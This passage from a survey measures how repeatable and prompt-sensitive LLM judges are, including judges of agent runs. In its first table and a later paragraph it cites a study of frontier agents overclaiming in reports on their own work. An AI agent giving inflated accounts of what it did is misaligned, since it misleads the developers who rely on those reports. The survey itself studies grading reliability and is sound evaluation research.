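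*Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of agents on open research problems, requires a submission to meet every relevant criterion, so one changed rating can flip the verdict. The benchmark therefore tests repeatability strictly. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each grade the same 52 submissions four times, and a result counts as consistent only if all four gradings match.

Judges of text answers have been less repeatable. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared 50 pairs of answers ten times at temperature zero, and two calls on the same pair gave different verdicts 6.4% of the time on average. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a language-model judge called Luna repeated 71 of 82 judgements. Yorke's *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports the highest rate of changed verdicts. GPT-4.1 compared two models' answers to 500 coding and mathematics prompts,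 and a rerun changed the outcome (win, loss or tie) on 21.2% of them.

| Study | What the judge graded | Judge | Different on a second grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Checklist items, agent runs | GPT-5.5 | 3.3% |
| *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* | Agents' reports on their own work | Claude Opus 4.8 | 3–4% (calculated) |
| *Pinned and Still Unstable* | Pairs of text answers | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.4% |
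| *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* | Text answers against a rubric | Luna | 13.4% |
| Yorke | Pairs of text answers | GPT-4.1 | 21.2% |

The tasks differ too much for the table to be used to rank the judges. Yorke deliberately chose two models of nearly equal strength, so many of the comparisons were close. Each outcome also combined two calls, one for each order of the answers, which gave it two chances to change. A rerun changed 43.4% of outcomes where GPT-4.1 had rated the answers equal, but only about 5% where it had a strong preference. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* found the same pattern in a system called Jev, which returns the probability that an answer meets a criterion. Every verdict that changed over five passes had an average probability within 0.1 of 0.5. So a developer can use a second grading to find close calls and send them to a person.

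Writing out reasons seems to make a judge less repeatable. When Yorke told GPT-4.1 to return only the verdict, reruns changed between 2.0% and 7.0% of outcomes, compared with 17.7% to 21.2% when it reasoned first. GPT-4.1 has no native thinking, so the verdict-only judge wrote almost nothing that could differ between calls, and its more consistent verdicts were not necessarily better.

### Repeatable judges that are wrong

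Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges in about 541,000 text comparisons at temperature zero. They measured agreement with human or benchmark labels, agreement between repeated gradings, and bias. The two main kinds of pair were chatbot answers from MT-Bench, labelled by expert preference, and 350 pairs from JudgeBench, labelled by objective correctness.

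For 17 of the judges, Norman and colleagues repeated the grading three to five times. They report Krippendorff's alpha, a measure like kappa that can handle more than two gradings. It averaged 0.94 on MT-Bench and 0.91 on JudgeBench. These are five of the judges on MT-Bench, with their kappa on JudgeBench in the last column:

| Judge | Raw agreement, ties excluded | Kappa | Repeatability (alpha) | Choice changes when order is swapped | Kappa on JudgeBench |
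|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.51 | 0.977 | 3.5% | 0.84 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.49 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.46 | 0.932 | 11.4% | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.5% | 0.44 | 0.988 | 12.2% | 0.58 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.41 | 0.992 | 18.9% | 0.29 |

Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge, yet it changed its choice on almost a fifth of MT-Bench pairs and 36.7% of JudgeBench pairs when the answers swapped places. A judge that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. Gemini 3.1 Pro was both repeatable and hardly affected by order. A judge that grades one run at a time can't have an order bias, though it can be just as consistently lenient.

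Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between raw agreement and kappa to chance agreement. Ties seem to explain most of it. Their raw agreement leaves out pairs that the experts called a tie. With three possible labels and a chance agreement of one third, 85% agreement would give

κ = (0.85 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33) ≈ 0.78

rather than the reported 0.49. In the similar votes that Zheng and colleagues collected, GPT-4's 66% agreement with experts, ties included, does give a kappa of about 0.49, and the experts' 63% agreement with each other gives about 0.44. The judges' kappas on MT-Bench are therefore low partly because people also disagree about which answers are equally good.

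JudgeBench separates the judges much better than MT-Bench, because each pair has a correct answer. GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 have almost the same kappa on MT-Bench (0.45 and 0.46) but differ widely on JudgeBench (0.31 and 0.61). Llama 3.3 70B falls from fifth place on MT-Bench to twentieth on JudgeBench. Checking whether an agent completed a task is closer to JudgeBench, so a judge's results on chatbot preferences are a poor guide to how well it will do this. Norman and colleagues used a single prompt template. They switched off native thinking or kept it to a minimum where they could, so the figures may not hold for a judge that thinks before scoring.

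Agreement can mislead in the same way when models answer questions instead of judging. For *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026), 53 people on a graduate course each drew 50 answers per question from a model, giving 265,000 answers in total. On GPQA, which consists of hard four-option science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini reached this level of agreement less often, though it was about as accurate overall.

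*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) notes that answers pooled across participants are not pure repeats, because the participants wrote their own prompts. However, Ding found the same pattern in a small rerun with one prompt and fixed model versions. Grading is a different task, so the 48% does not estimate a judge's error rate. Agreement correlated positively with correctness in every condition, but only weakly (Spearman correlations from 0.20 to 0.59).

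### Separating the judge from the answers

If a judge's scores change after an edit to its prompt, it can be hard to tell how much of their spread comes from the judge and how much from the answers. Exam designers have a similar problem, and use item response theory to separate a pupil's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, apply it to judges of text and images. Their model gives the probability that an answer scores at least k:

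P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

Here θ is the answer's underlying quality, βₖ is the quality at which a score of k or more has a 50% chance, and α measures how sharply the judge responds to quality. Suppose an answer has a quality of 1 and β₄ is 0.5. The chance of a 4 or better is 73% with α = 2, but only 56% with α = 0.5. Each version of the prompt gets its own α and β, while each answer keeps the same θ, so the statistical model can attribute a change in scores to the prompt.

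Choi and colleagues wrote four versions of each prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. They then set two requirements for the judge:

- The spread of quality among answers with the same score should vary by less than 10% between versions (a coefficient of variation below 0.1).
- More than 70% of the variance in the estimated qualities should reflect real differences between answers, not uncertainty in the estimates.

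A judge can meet one requirement and fail the other. When GPT-4o mini graded the factual consistency of news summaries, it met the second requirement, with 88% of the variance in its scores coming from real differences between summaries. But its coefficient of variation was 0.92, so its scores depended heavily on the prompt. A Gemini 2.5 model had the opposite problem, with a coefficient of 0.07 but only 55% of variance from real differences. Of the 28 combinations of seven judges and four summary criteria, only nine met both requirements. For dialogue replies, at most two of 35 did.

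Choi and colleagues compare a judge with human annotators only if it meets both criteria. They look at how widely each spreads the answers in quality, and how far apart the two distributions are. A judge can use as wide a range as people do and still be more lenient throughout.

However, the coefficient would barely change if one version of the prompt lowered every score by a point, because the answers would stay in the same groups. The comparison of distributions also does not account for which answer received which quality rating, so a judge could match people's distribution while ranking the answers quite differently. The four versions do not include an unchanged repeat, so some of the variation attributed to typos may be ordinary variation between calls. Developers still need to count changed scores and compare individual grades with human labels.

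### Thirteen scales for the same answers

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Scores*, kept the answers, criteria and judge the same and changed only the range of numbers. GPT-5-mini, at low reasoning effort, wrote 2,284 answers to problems in mathematics, science, coding, instruction following and open-ended chat, and then graded them on 13 scales. The prompt asked for a single number between the minimum and maximum, without an explanation or any description of what the numbers meant. Kim and colleagues converted each score to a common 0–100 range:

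converted score = 100 × (score − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

Compared with the 0–5 scale, 14.2% of scores on the other 12 scales moved by more than 10 points, and 5.7% by more than 20. These are some of the scales, with the last column calculated from the published counts:

| Scale | Average on Arena-Hard (open-ended chat) | Average on IFEval (instruction following) | Moved more than 10 points, all answers |
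|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 97.4 | 83.2 | baseline |
| 0 to 10 | 93.3 | 81.4 | 9.6% |
| 0 to 100 | 93.3 | 82.5 | 10.7% |
| −5 to 2 | 98.0 | 82.7 | 13.8% |
| 0 to 1 | 94.9 | 80.2 | 15.6% |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 88.3 | 77.2 | 19.4% |
| 0.74 to 1.48 | 89.9 | 77.6 | 24.0% |

Rounding can't explain all of these differences. Suppose the judge had an exact opinion of each answer and rounded it to the nearest whole number on the scale. Whole numbers from 0 to 5 are 20 points apart after conversion, so rounding could make scores on the 0–5 and 0–100 scales differ by at most 10 points. For example, an answer worth 89 points would get a 4 on the 0–5 scale, which converts to 80, and an 89 on the 0–100 scale. The same limit applies to the scales from 0 to 10, 0 to 50, 0 to 1,000 and −5 to 5. Across these five scales, about 10% of scores moved by more than 10 points.

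Repeating the grading on the same scale could produce those differences. On the 0–5 scale, a second grading that turned a 4 into a 5 would raise the converted score by 20 points. If that happened to one answer in ten, the ordinary scales might have no effect of their own. Kim and colleagues set the temperature to zero but did not grade the answers again on the baseline scale, so an unknown part of the 14.2% is run-to-run variation.

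Rounding can distort scores more on the unusual scales. On the scale from 0.74 to 1.48, a judge that writes one decimal place can give at most 1.4, which converts to 89 out of 100, so even a perfect answer loses 11 points. Between 0.3 and 0.7, each step of 0.1 equals 25 points. On the scale from −5 to 2, with whole numbers only, an answer that deserves 91 gets 86, while on the baseline it gets 100.

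The averages are stronger evidence of a real effect, because random changes mostly cancel in an average of 500 answers. On Arena-Hard, the average was 7.5 points lower on the 0.74–1.48 scale than on the 0–5 baseline. But the baseline average was unusually high, about three to four points above the averages on the 0–10, 0–50, 0–100 and 0–1,000 scales. When Kim and colleagues used the 0–100 scale as the baseline instead, the share of Arena-Hard scores on the 0.74–1.48 scale that moved by more than 10 points fell from 28.8% to 13.8%.

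The largest score changes came from ranges that end just above a familiar number. On a scale from 6.2 to 7.2, an average of 81.5% of scores moved by more than 10 points from the 0–100 baseline, compared with 16.0% on a scale from 6 to 7. GPT-5-mini gave 58.5% of answers a 7.0, apparently treating it as the top mark, but 7.0 converts to only 80 out of 100. On a scale from 1.3 to 2.04, where 2.0 converts to 95, only 12.1% of scores moved that much. GPT-5-mini may therefore have rated the answers much as before, with most of the changes coming from the conversion.

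Kim and colleagues found support for this explanation when they told the judge to give the maximum score to a fully correct answer and the minimum to a completely wrong one. With the 6.2–7.2 scale, the share of mathematics scores that were more than 10 points away from the 0–5 baseline fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. On Arena-Hard it fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%, probably because it is less clear what a perfect answer to an open-ended question would be. Listing every allowed score helped less than this instruction.

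Sensitivity also varied between judges. On science and mathematics questions, switching the scale from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48 moved scores by more than 10 points on 5.3% of answers for Qwen3.7-Plus, 12.7% for GPT-5.4 and 99.1% for the small Llama 3.1 8B. Larger models were usually steadier, but Qwen3 8B's scores moved less than Qwen3 32B's, and Llama 3.1 70B's scores still moved by that much on 94.0% of answers.

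Nobody would grade agents on a scale from 6.2 to 7.2. A rubric that describes each number, such as the one Apollo Research used for severity, may also keep scores steadier, but Kim and colleagues leave rubric-guided grading as an open question. Their results still give developers good reason not to convert old 0–5 scores to percentages and compare them with new scores out of 100.

### Favourite numbers

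A preference for certain numbers also appears on ordinary scales. Asato, Shirai and Kertkeidkachorn (2026) measured it in *Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* by asking five small open models for random numbers within the range of the scoring scale. A model with no preference would give each number the same probability. Asato and colleagues then had the models grade text, lowering the probability of each model's preferred scores and raising that of the others.

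For example, suppose a judge gives equal probability to scores of 3 and 4 on a five-point scale. When asked for a random number from that scale, it picks 4 with probability 0.4 and 3 with probability 0.1, whereas an even choice would give each 0.2. A full correction halves the weight of the 4 and doubles that of the 3, which changes the odds from 1:1 to 4:1 in favour of the 3. Asato and colleagues usually applied only part of this correction, and used labelled examples to choose how much.

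The best version of the correction cut the mean squared error for summaries from 2.15 to 1.02 on a five-point scale and raised the average Spearman correlation from 0.34 to 0.38. The correlation for judging how similar two sentences are rose from 0.62 to 0.72, but one model, Llama 3.1 8B, accounted for about four fifths of that gain. The correction hardly helped with grading chatbot answers. An existing method that measures a model's preferences with an empty input did better on some tasks.

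The preference is therefore real, but its size depends on the model, the task and the range. Models probably learn it from how often people use each number in ratings, though these experiments didn't test where it comes from. The correction also requires access to token probabilities, and it has not been tried on agent runs.

### Wording, layout and the order of the rubric

Dev and colleagues also tested judges on text answers after changing only the layout or the phrasing. They added blank lines, extra spaces or indentation, or paraphrased the text, and counted how often the judge's score matched the expected one. They also graded unchanged copies. These are the averages for four judges:

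| Change to the text | Student essays, scored 1–6 | Safety answers (FORTRESS), yes or no | Harmful content (HarmBench), yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37.5% | 83.3% | 68.2% |
| Layout (three tests) | 35.0–52.5% | 72.5–82.5% | 50.0–61.7% |
| Paraphrase | 60.0% | 57.5% | 71.7% |

Of the tests by Dev and colleagues, only HarmBench fits reasonably well with their conclusion that layout changes do more harm than paraphrases. On the essays, the judges matched the expected score about as rarely on unchanged copies as on copies with a changed layout, and on FORTRESS the paraphrases did the most harm. Each test started from only ten texts, so one text can move a judge's result by ten percentage points.

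*JudgeSense* (2026) controls better for variation between repeated runs. It gave 25 judges 880 items under two differently worded instructions with the same meaning, and compared each judge's agreement across the wordings with its agreement with itself on identical prompts. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, and on two of them by more than a threshold set for a practically meaningful effect. Scoring on an ordered scale was the least stable. This comparison can also make a judge look more stable than it is. One judge seemed less sensitive to wording when it ran inside agent software, but only because its agreement with itself on identical prompts had fallen more than its agreement across wordings.

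Asato and colleagues cite work by a different Li and colleagues, who found that scores also changed substantially with the order in which the rubric lists the scores, the symbols used for them, and whether the prompt includes a reference answer with its score. Asato and colleagues give no effect sizes. Order probably matters because a model may favour options from one end of a list, and symbols because letters and digits carry different associations from training. A reference answer with its score probably matters because it gives the judge a point of comparison, which may help if the answer is typical and mislead if it isn't. When Kim and colleagues wrote the judge's instructions in Korean instead of English, the share of coding scores that moved by more than 10 points between the 0–5 and 0.74–1.48 scales rose from 19.4% to 47.4%.

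There is much less evidence from agent runs. *AgentVidBench* (2026), which grades agents that answer questions about videos, tests its judge with a paraphrased rubric and with three different models. Under all three models, runs that reached the right answer scored substantially higher than runs that did not. This supports comparing groups of runs, but individual scores could still differ a lot between judges. Jeung and colleagues, who studied robots, reworded the robot's task but not the rubric. No published study appears to have reworded a rubric for agent runs and subtracted the variation between repeated gradings with the rubric unchanged, or to have tested the effects of rubric order, score labels or number ranges on the grading of agent runs.

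A hint that the agent may have failed clearly does affect judges of agents. In *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), the judge could read the whole run, execute code and tests, and inspect the agent's workspace. A note from someone who had only skimmed the run, and thought the agent might have failed, still flipped about one in ten of the judge's correct verdicts. Some of those might have changed on a plain rerun, but probably not that many, if this judge was anywhere near as repeatable as Claude Opus 4.8. Such a hint is weak evidence of failure, so a judge could reasonably look harder, but the hint shouldn't overrule what the judge can check. Developers who pass a cheaper model's warning to a stronger judge should therefore compare the judge's verdicts with and without the warning.

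### Individual grades, averages and rankings

Yorke's experiment measures changes to individual outcomes and to the average on the same answers, and compares both with unchanged reruns. The excess in this table is the share of changed outcomes beyond the average rerun rate of the two prompts involved:

| Change to GPT-4.1's prompt | Change in average score (0–100) | Outcomes changed | Excess over reruns | Winner reversed |
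|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | about 1 point | 21.2% | – | 2.0% |
| Describe the task as coding assistance | +0.5 | 23.3% | 3.8 points | 2.9% |
| Put accuracy first | −0.5 | 26.9% | 6.7 points | 5.1% |
| Return only the verdict | −4.1 | 41.6% | 28.2 points | 4.0% |

Putting accuracy first changed many individual outcomes but barely moved the average, because the changes went both ways. In a more extreme case, Yorke found that replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash changed 38.3% of outcomes but moved the average by only 0.2 points. A developer who uses each verdict as a training label would get quite different data, even though the average barely changes.

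Asking only for the verdict changed the average as well, mainly because ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%, but it rarely reversed the winner. This prompt also dropped the instructions to write a reference answer and look for errors, so the missing reasoning may not be the only cause.

For pass/fail grades, the effect of repetition on an average is easy to estimate. If a share d of n verdicts changes, and each change is equally likely to go either way, the pass rate typically moves by about

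√(d / n)

If regrading changes 3.5% of verdicts, independently and equally often in each direction, the change in an agent's pass rate has a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points over 774 runs. This is consistent with *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, where resampling the verdicts moved every headline rate by less than one point. Over 100 runs, the standard deviation is 1.9 points, enough to reverse the ranking of two agents whose pass rates differ by a point or two.

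Changing the scale shifts average scores in one direction, so grading more runs doesn't remove the error. When Kim and colleagues graded eight models on Arena-Hard, changing the scale from 0–5 to 0.74–1.48 lowered the best model's score by 7.2 points and the weakest model's by 12.3. The models stayed in the same order on all six scales tested, even though some adjacent models were less than two points apart. But a change of scale can affect whether a model meets a fixed pass mark. GPT-OSS-120B scored 91.1 on one scale and 84.3 on the other, so it would meet a pass mark of 85 only on the first.

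Rankings change more easily when models' scores are close, and repeating the grading can be enough to change them. In three gradings with the same setup, GPT-4.1 placed one model 11th, 7th and 11th of 28 on Arena-Hard's leaderboard, because several neighbouring models were within about two points of it. In *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark of text tasks, GPT-4o mini repeated the grading ten times, and the uncertainty in the average scores was still about as large as the usual gap between neighbouring models. A team comparing two versions of an agent can at least grade both with the same judge, prompt and scale, and repeat the grading to see whether the order holds.

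## Experiments that switch the judge's reasoning on and off

A developer also has to decide how much a judge should reason before it grades. In the closest test on agent runs, thinking made the largest model much better at recognising when an agent had finished part of its task, but worse at recognising when that part was impossible. Results from text answers are mixed too, partly because the experiments compare different things:

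- A written rationale against none: the prompt tells the judge to explain itself before the verdict, or to return only the verdict.
- Native thinking against none: the prompt stays the same, and the experimenter switches the model's thinking on or off.
- More effort against less: the model thinks in both cases, and the experimenter changes how much.

A result from one of these comparisons may not hold for another.

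### Desktop runs at six effort levels

*OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on runs by agents that operate a Linux desktop with clicks and keystrokes. The benchmark has 305 tasks, divided into 2,814 subgoals that the agent must complete in order. One task is to produce a quarterly business review, made up of a spreadsheet with a chart, a written report and a slide presentation. Runs average 55 steps.

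For every step, human annotators recorded which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was feasible, whether the step made progress, and whether it completed the subgoal. A reviewer also labelled each run before seeing the annotator's work. Their labels agreed closely, with kappas from 0.85 for feasibility to 0.99 for which subgoal the agent was working on.

The judge receives the whole run in one call, with a screenshot of every step. It returns only the labels, without a written rationale, so the experiment isolates native thinking. A call could contain 500 megabytes of screenshots, which only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models handled. The judges are therefore three sizes of GPT-5.6, named Sol, Terra and Luna from largest to smallest, each run with thinking off and at five effort levels.

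Wang and colleagues score the step labels with macro-F1. F1 combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 calculates this separately for the "yes" and the "no" labels and averages the two, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. The annotators marked 15.3% of the feasibility labels "no". A judge that always answered "feasible" would agree with 84.7% of their labels, but its macro-F1 would be only about 46 out of 100. These are Sol's results, with the independent reviewer's in the last row:

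| Effort | Target | Feasible | Progress | Complete | Mean of the four | Subgoals with correct final status | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.5 | 67.5 | 69.5 | 67.8 | 74.8 | 83.8% | $189 |
| Low | 95.8 | 65.9 | 65.2 | 86.8 | 78.4 | 89.1% | $193 |
| Medium | 96.8 | 64.1 | 68.1 | 91.3 | 80.1 | 92.9% | $199 |
| High | 97.0 | 65.8 | 69.8 | 93.3 | 81.5 | 93.7% | $206 |
| Extra high | 97.2 | 65.3 | 71.6 | 93.8 | 82.0 | 93.9% | $220 |
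| Maximum | 97.0 | 61.9 | 74.7 | 94.3 | 82.0 | 94.1% | $250 |
| Human reviewer | 98.4 | 91.6 | 94.1 | 97.6 | 95.4 | 95.6% | – |

Completion accounts for 6.6 of the 7.2 points that the mean gained between no thinking and maximum effort. Most of that improvement came at low effort, which raised the completion score by 19 points and the total cost by $4. Thinking adds little to the cost because the judge reads about 145,000 tokens per run at any setting. Even at maximum effort, Sol cost only 32% more than with thinking off.

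Wang and colleagues score feasibility only where the judge named the right subgoals, progress only where feasibility was also right, and completion only where progress was right too. The completion score of 94.3 therefore leaves out the steps on which Sol misjudged feasibility or progress, which are probably harder than average. The set of scored steps also changes with the effort level, so the completion scores in the table aren't strictly comparable. The share of subgoals with the correct final status isn't restricted in this way, and it rose from 83.8% to 94.1%, so Sol did get better at recognising completed work.

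Sol also had unusual room to improve. These are the mean step scores of all three judges:

| Judge | None | Low | Medium | High | Extra high | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | 74.8 | 78.4 | 80.1 | 81.5 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Terra | 77.2 | 75.6 | 76.2 | 77.1 | 79.3 | 80.9 |
| Luna | 71.0 | 70.6 | 71.3 | 72.9 | 74.5 | 75.7 |

With thinking off, Sol's completion score was 67.8, far below Terra's 82.8 and even Luna's 81.2, although all three scored between 93 and 95 at maximum effort. Between no thinking and maximum effort, Terra's mean score rose by 3.7 points and Luna's by 4.7. These gains are probably a better guide to what thinking adds than Sol's gain of 7.2.

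Judges sometimes scored worse with low-effort thinking than with no thinking. Terra scored 1.6 points lower at low effort, and it exceeded its no-thinking score only at extra-high effort. Wang and colleagues ran each judge once, but in early trials the mean had varied by no more than 0.6 points over three runs. Terra's loss is therefore probably real, while Luna's 0.4-point difference could be due to chance.

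They suggest that a small thinking budget cuts the model's reasoning short, whereas a model with thinking off relies on computation in its hidden layers. At low effort the judges wrote only about 400 to 650 more tokens per run than with thinking off, or roughly a dozen per step, so they could do little reasoning about each step. But Sol improved a great deal on the same small budget, so the explanation is incomplete at best.

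A smaller model can also match a larger one when it uses more reasoning effort. Terra at maximum effort scored slightly higher than Sol at medium effort and cost 22% less. Luna at maximum effort matched Terra at low effort for about a sixth of the price.

### Infeasible subgoals

The share of subgoals that Sol labelled infeasible fell from 9.7% with thinking off to 5.1% at maximum effort, while the annotators labelled 15.3% infeasible. If these shares also hold on the scored steps, the macro-F1 figures imply that Sol correctly identified about 35% of the infeasible cases with thinking off and about 21% at maximum effort. Terra's feasibility score also fell between these two settings, from 65.2 to 62.0, while Luna's was 58.9 at both.

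Wang and colleagues suspect that feasibility is partly subjective. A menu option can seem not to exist until someone opens the right submenu. Subjectivity could explain why people agree less about feasibility, but it doesn't explain why the judge moved steadily towards "feasible".

Missing instructions may be a better explanation. The annotators' guidelines list what makes a subgoal infeasible, such as an application bug or an unavailable file. They also rule out most workarounds. If a required file is missing and the agent creates a substitute, the original subgoal usually still counts as infeasible. The judge's prompt includes none of this guidance. The judge is told only to decide whether the subgoal is feasible, and the sample answer marks every step as feasible. A judge that thinks for longer has more opportunity to find a workaround and accept it. Adding the guidelines to the prompt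 and rerunning the judge at all six effort levels would test this explanation.

The same omission may have lowered the progress scores. Under the guidelines, checking finished work usually doesn't count as progress, but the judge wasn't given that rule.

The size of the decline is uncertain because the infeasible steps come in clusters. Only about 56 subgoals ended as attempted but infeasible, and agents spent an average of 19 steps on each, so one misjudged subgoal can change many labels at once. More than half of Sol's decline occurred between extra high and maximum effort, and a handful of subgoals might account for that part.

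The error doesn't affect the benchmark's main ranking of agents, which counts only subgoals that people judged feasible. But if a developer doesn't have those human labels, an impossible subgoal that the judge wrongly treats as feasible will count as the agent's failure.

### Native thinking on pairs of text answers

Most other comparisons of thinking on and off have small open models judge text answers. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Each judge chose between two answers, with thinking on and off, on three benchmarks that supply the correct choice. Thinking improved accuracy most, relative to the extra tokens it used, in mathematics and coding. It helped little with safety and knowledge questions, and sometimes lowered accuracy.

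Zhang and colleagues also looked at how often the judge chose the same answer with and without thinking. When the answers match, thinking only adds computation. When they differ, a developer who knew which mode to trust could get more accurate judgments than either mode gives alone. This potential gain was smaller for larger models because they were already more accurate without thinking.

Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, compared thinking with other ways of helping a small judge. They used Qwen3 models on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs, and presented every pair in both orders. These are the accuracies of the 4-billion-parameter model:

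| Version of the judge | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Maths and code | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 1.0× |
| No thinking, with a rubric | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% | 1.3× |
| No thinking, with a reference answer | 95.1% | 70.3% | 90.0% | 85.7% | 1.4× |
| Thinking | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 1.8× |

Averaged over the four categories, thinking added 10.5 points and used 1.82 times the computation. Including seven worked examples in the prompt added 4.5 points and used more than eight times the computation.

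Jayarao and colleagues write that the gap between thinking and non-thinking models was consistently largest on hard chat questions. In their figures, however, the gap is larger on maths and code at all three model sizes they tested, by a wide margin for the two smaller models. The figures agree with what Zhang and colleagues found. They also make sense, because a judge can check a calculation or trace a program line by line, while a chat answer often has nothing comparable to check.

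Safety was the exception, with a rubric helping much more than thinking. The 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 71.6% on safety with thinking off, 71.7% with it on, and 84.5% with a rubric. The rubrics describe a proper refusal and include a warning against refusing harmless requests. But Jayarao and colleagues wrote a separate rubric for each part of the benchmark, so a rubric may have partly revealed which kind of answer was correct. A developer grading mixed requests wouldn't have that advantage.

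Thinking also made the 4-billion-parameter judge less sensitive to the order of the answers. When they were swapped, it gave the same verdict on 91.3% of pairs, up from 83.4% without thinking. But thinking did not make up for the small size of the 0.6-billion-parameter judge, which still scored below 50% on both hard chat and safety, worse than guessing.

### Verdicts with and without a written rationale

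Apollo Research suggested that thinking added little to its frontier judges because they also wrote detailed rationales. Thinking made more difference to the judges in *OSWorld-Pro*, which wrote no rationales. The studies differ in too many other ways to confirm the explanation, but the contrast is a reason to test rationales separately from thinking.

Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested 13 judges of text answers with two prompts, one that asks for an explanation before the verdict and one that forbids any explanation. For each of 650 questions, the judge compared six answers in all 15 possible pairs and saw each pair in both orders. In the easy set, the answers come from six models of very different ability. In the hard set, all six answers come from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the differences between them are small.

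The study measures consistency instead of accuracy. A pair counts as inconsistent if swapping the answers does not reverse the verdict. These are the shares of inconsistent pairs for seven of the judges:

| Judge | Easy set, with rationale | Easy set, verdict only | Hard set, with rationale | Hard set, verdict only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 8.2% | 25.0% | 24.4% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3% | 15.2% | 43.6% | 44.7% |
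| DeepSeek V3 (March 2025 version) | 15.7% | 12.9% | 46.7% | 34.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.4% | 15.2% | 50.2% | 41.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 13.3% | 19.1% | 41.5% | 55.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 16.2% | 18.0% | 41.3% | 64.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22.1% | 36.4% | 57.3% | 62.5% |

On the easy set, ten of the 13 judges became less consistent without a rationale. On the hard set, seven became less consistent and six became more consistent. The strongest judges stayed stable, but the other results fit less well with Feng and colleagues' description, in which weaker models become less consistent while some of the strongest stay stable. GPT-4o mini, one of the weaker judges, became more consistent on both sets, and the small Qwen3 4B hardly changed. The much larger Qwen3 30B lost the most consistency on the hard set.

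Some of the stable judges may have kept reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, whose inconsistency on the hard set rose only from 39.6% to 41.3%, reason before answering whether or not the prompt asks for an explanation, so the experiment removed only their visible text. GPT-5 Chat is better evidence that a capable model can do without a rationale, because it is the non-thinking version of GPT-5 and its results changed by only about one point.

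A judge may also become more consistent by being more cautious and calling more ties. A judge that called every pair a tie would be perfectly consistent on this measure but useless. Yorke's verdict-only prompt produced many more ties, and something similar could explain part of the improvement in GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek V3. Across the 13 judges, inconsistency correlated strongly with errors on questions that have known answers (Spearman's ρ = 0.89). But all the judges used the same prompt, and changing the prompt could alter consistency without altering accuracy.

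### How a rationale narrows the scores

Reasoning can also remove information from a numeric grade. Suppose a judge scores two agent runs from 1 to 10. Without reasoning, it gives run A a 6 with probability 0.4 and a 7 with probability 0.6. It gives run B a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4. The probability-weighted scores are

run A: 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 7 = 6.6

run B: 0.6 × 7 + 0.4 × 8 = 7.4

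Now suppose the judge writes an explanation before scoring, and for both runs that explanation makes a 7 almost certain. Both averages become 7, so they no longer show that run B was better.

A developer who reads only the printed score may not notice any loss, because 7 was already the most probable score for both runs. The loss most harms developers who use the token probabilities to separate close cases.

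The narrowing happens because the judge commits to one line of reasoning. Another explanation of the same run might have mentioned a different flaw and led to a different score. The total spread has two parts:

variance of the score = average variance given one rationale + variance of the average score between rationales

After the judge has written a single rationale, its token probabilities reflect only the variance in the score given that rationale. Sampling several rationales and averaging the scores would also account for the variance between rationales, but each sample requires another call to the judge.

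In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), Victor Wang, Zhang and Choi had judges score chatbot answers from 1 to 9, either directly or after writing a brief explanation. They converted the scale to run from 0 to 1 and calculated the standard deviation of the judge's probability distribution over possible scores for each answer. On RewardBench, explaining first reduced GPT-4o's average standard deviation from 0.103 to 0.039, or from about 0.8 points to 0.3 on the original scale. Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.101 to 0.060.

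They then checked which version more often gave the better answer the higher score, counting a tie as half right. With probability-weighted scores, judging without an explanation won 30 of 40 comparisons across models, text categories and ways of scoring. These are the overall accuracies on RewardBench when the judge scored each answer separately:

| Judge | Printed score, explained | Printed score, not explained | Weighted score, explained | Weighted score, not explained |
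|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 84.0% | 87.4% | 88.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69.6% | 72.2% | 72.7% | 79.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 60.4% | 62.7% | 63.8% | 72.1% |
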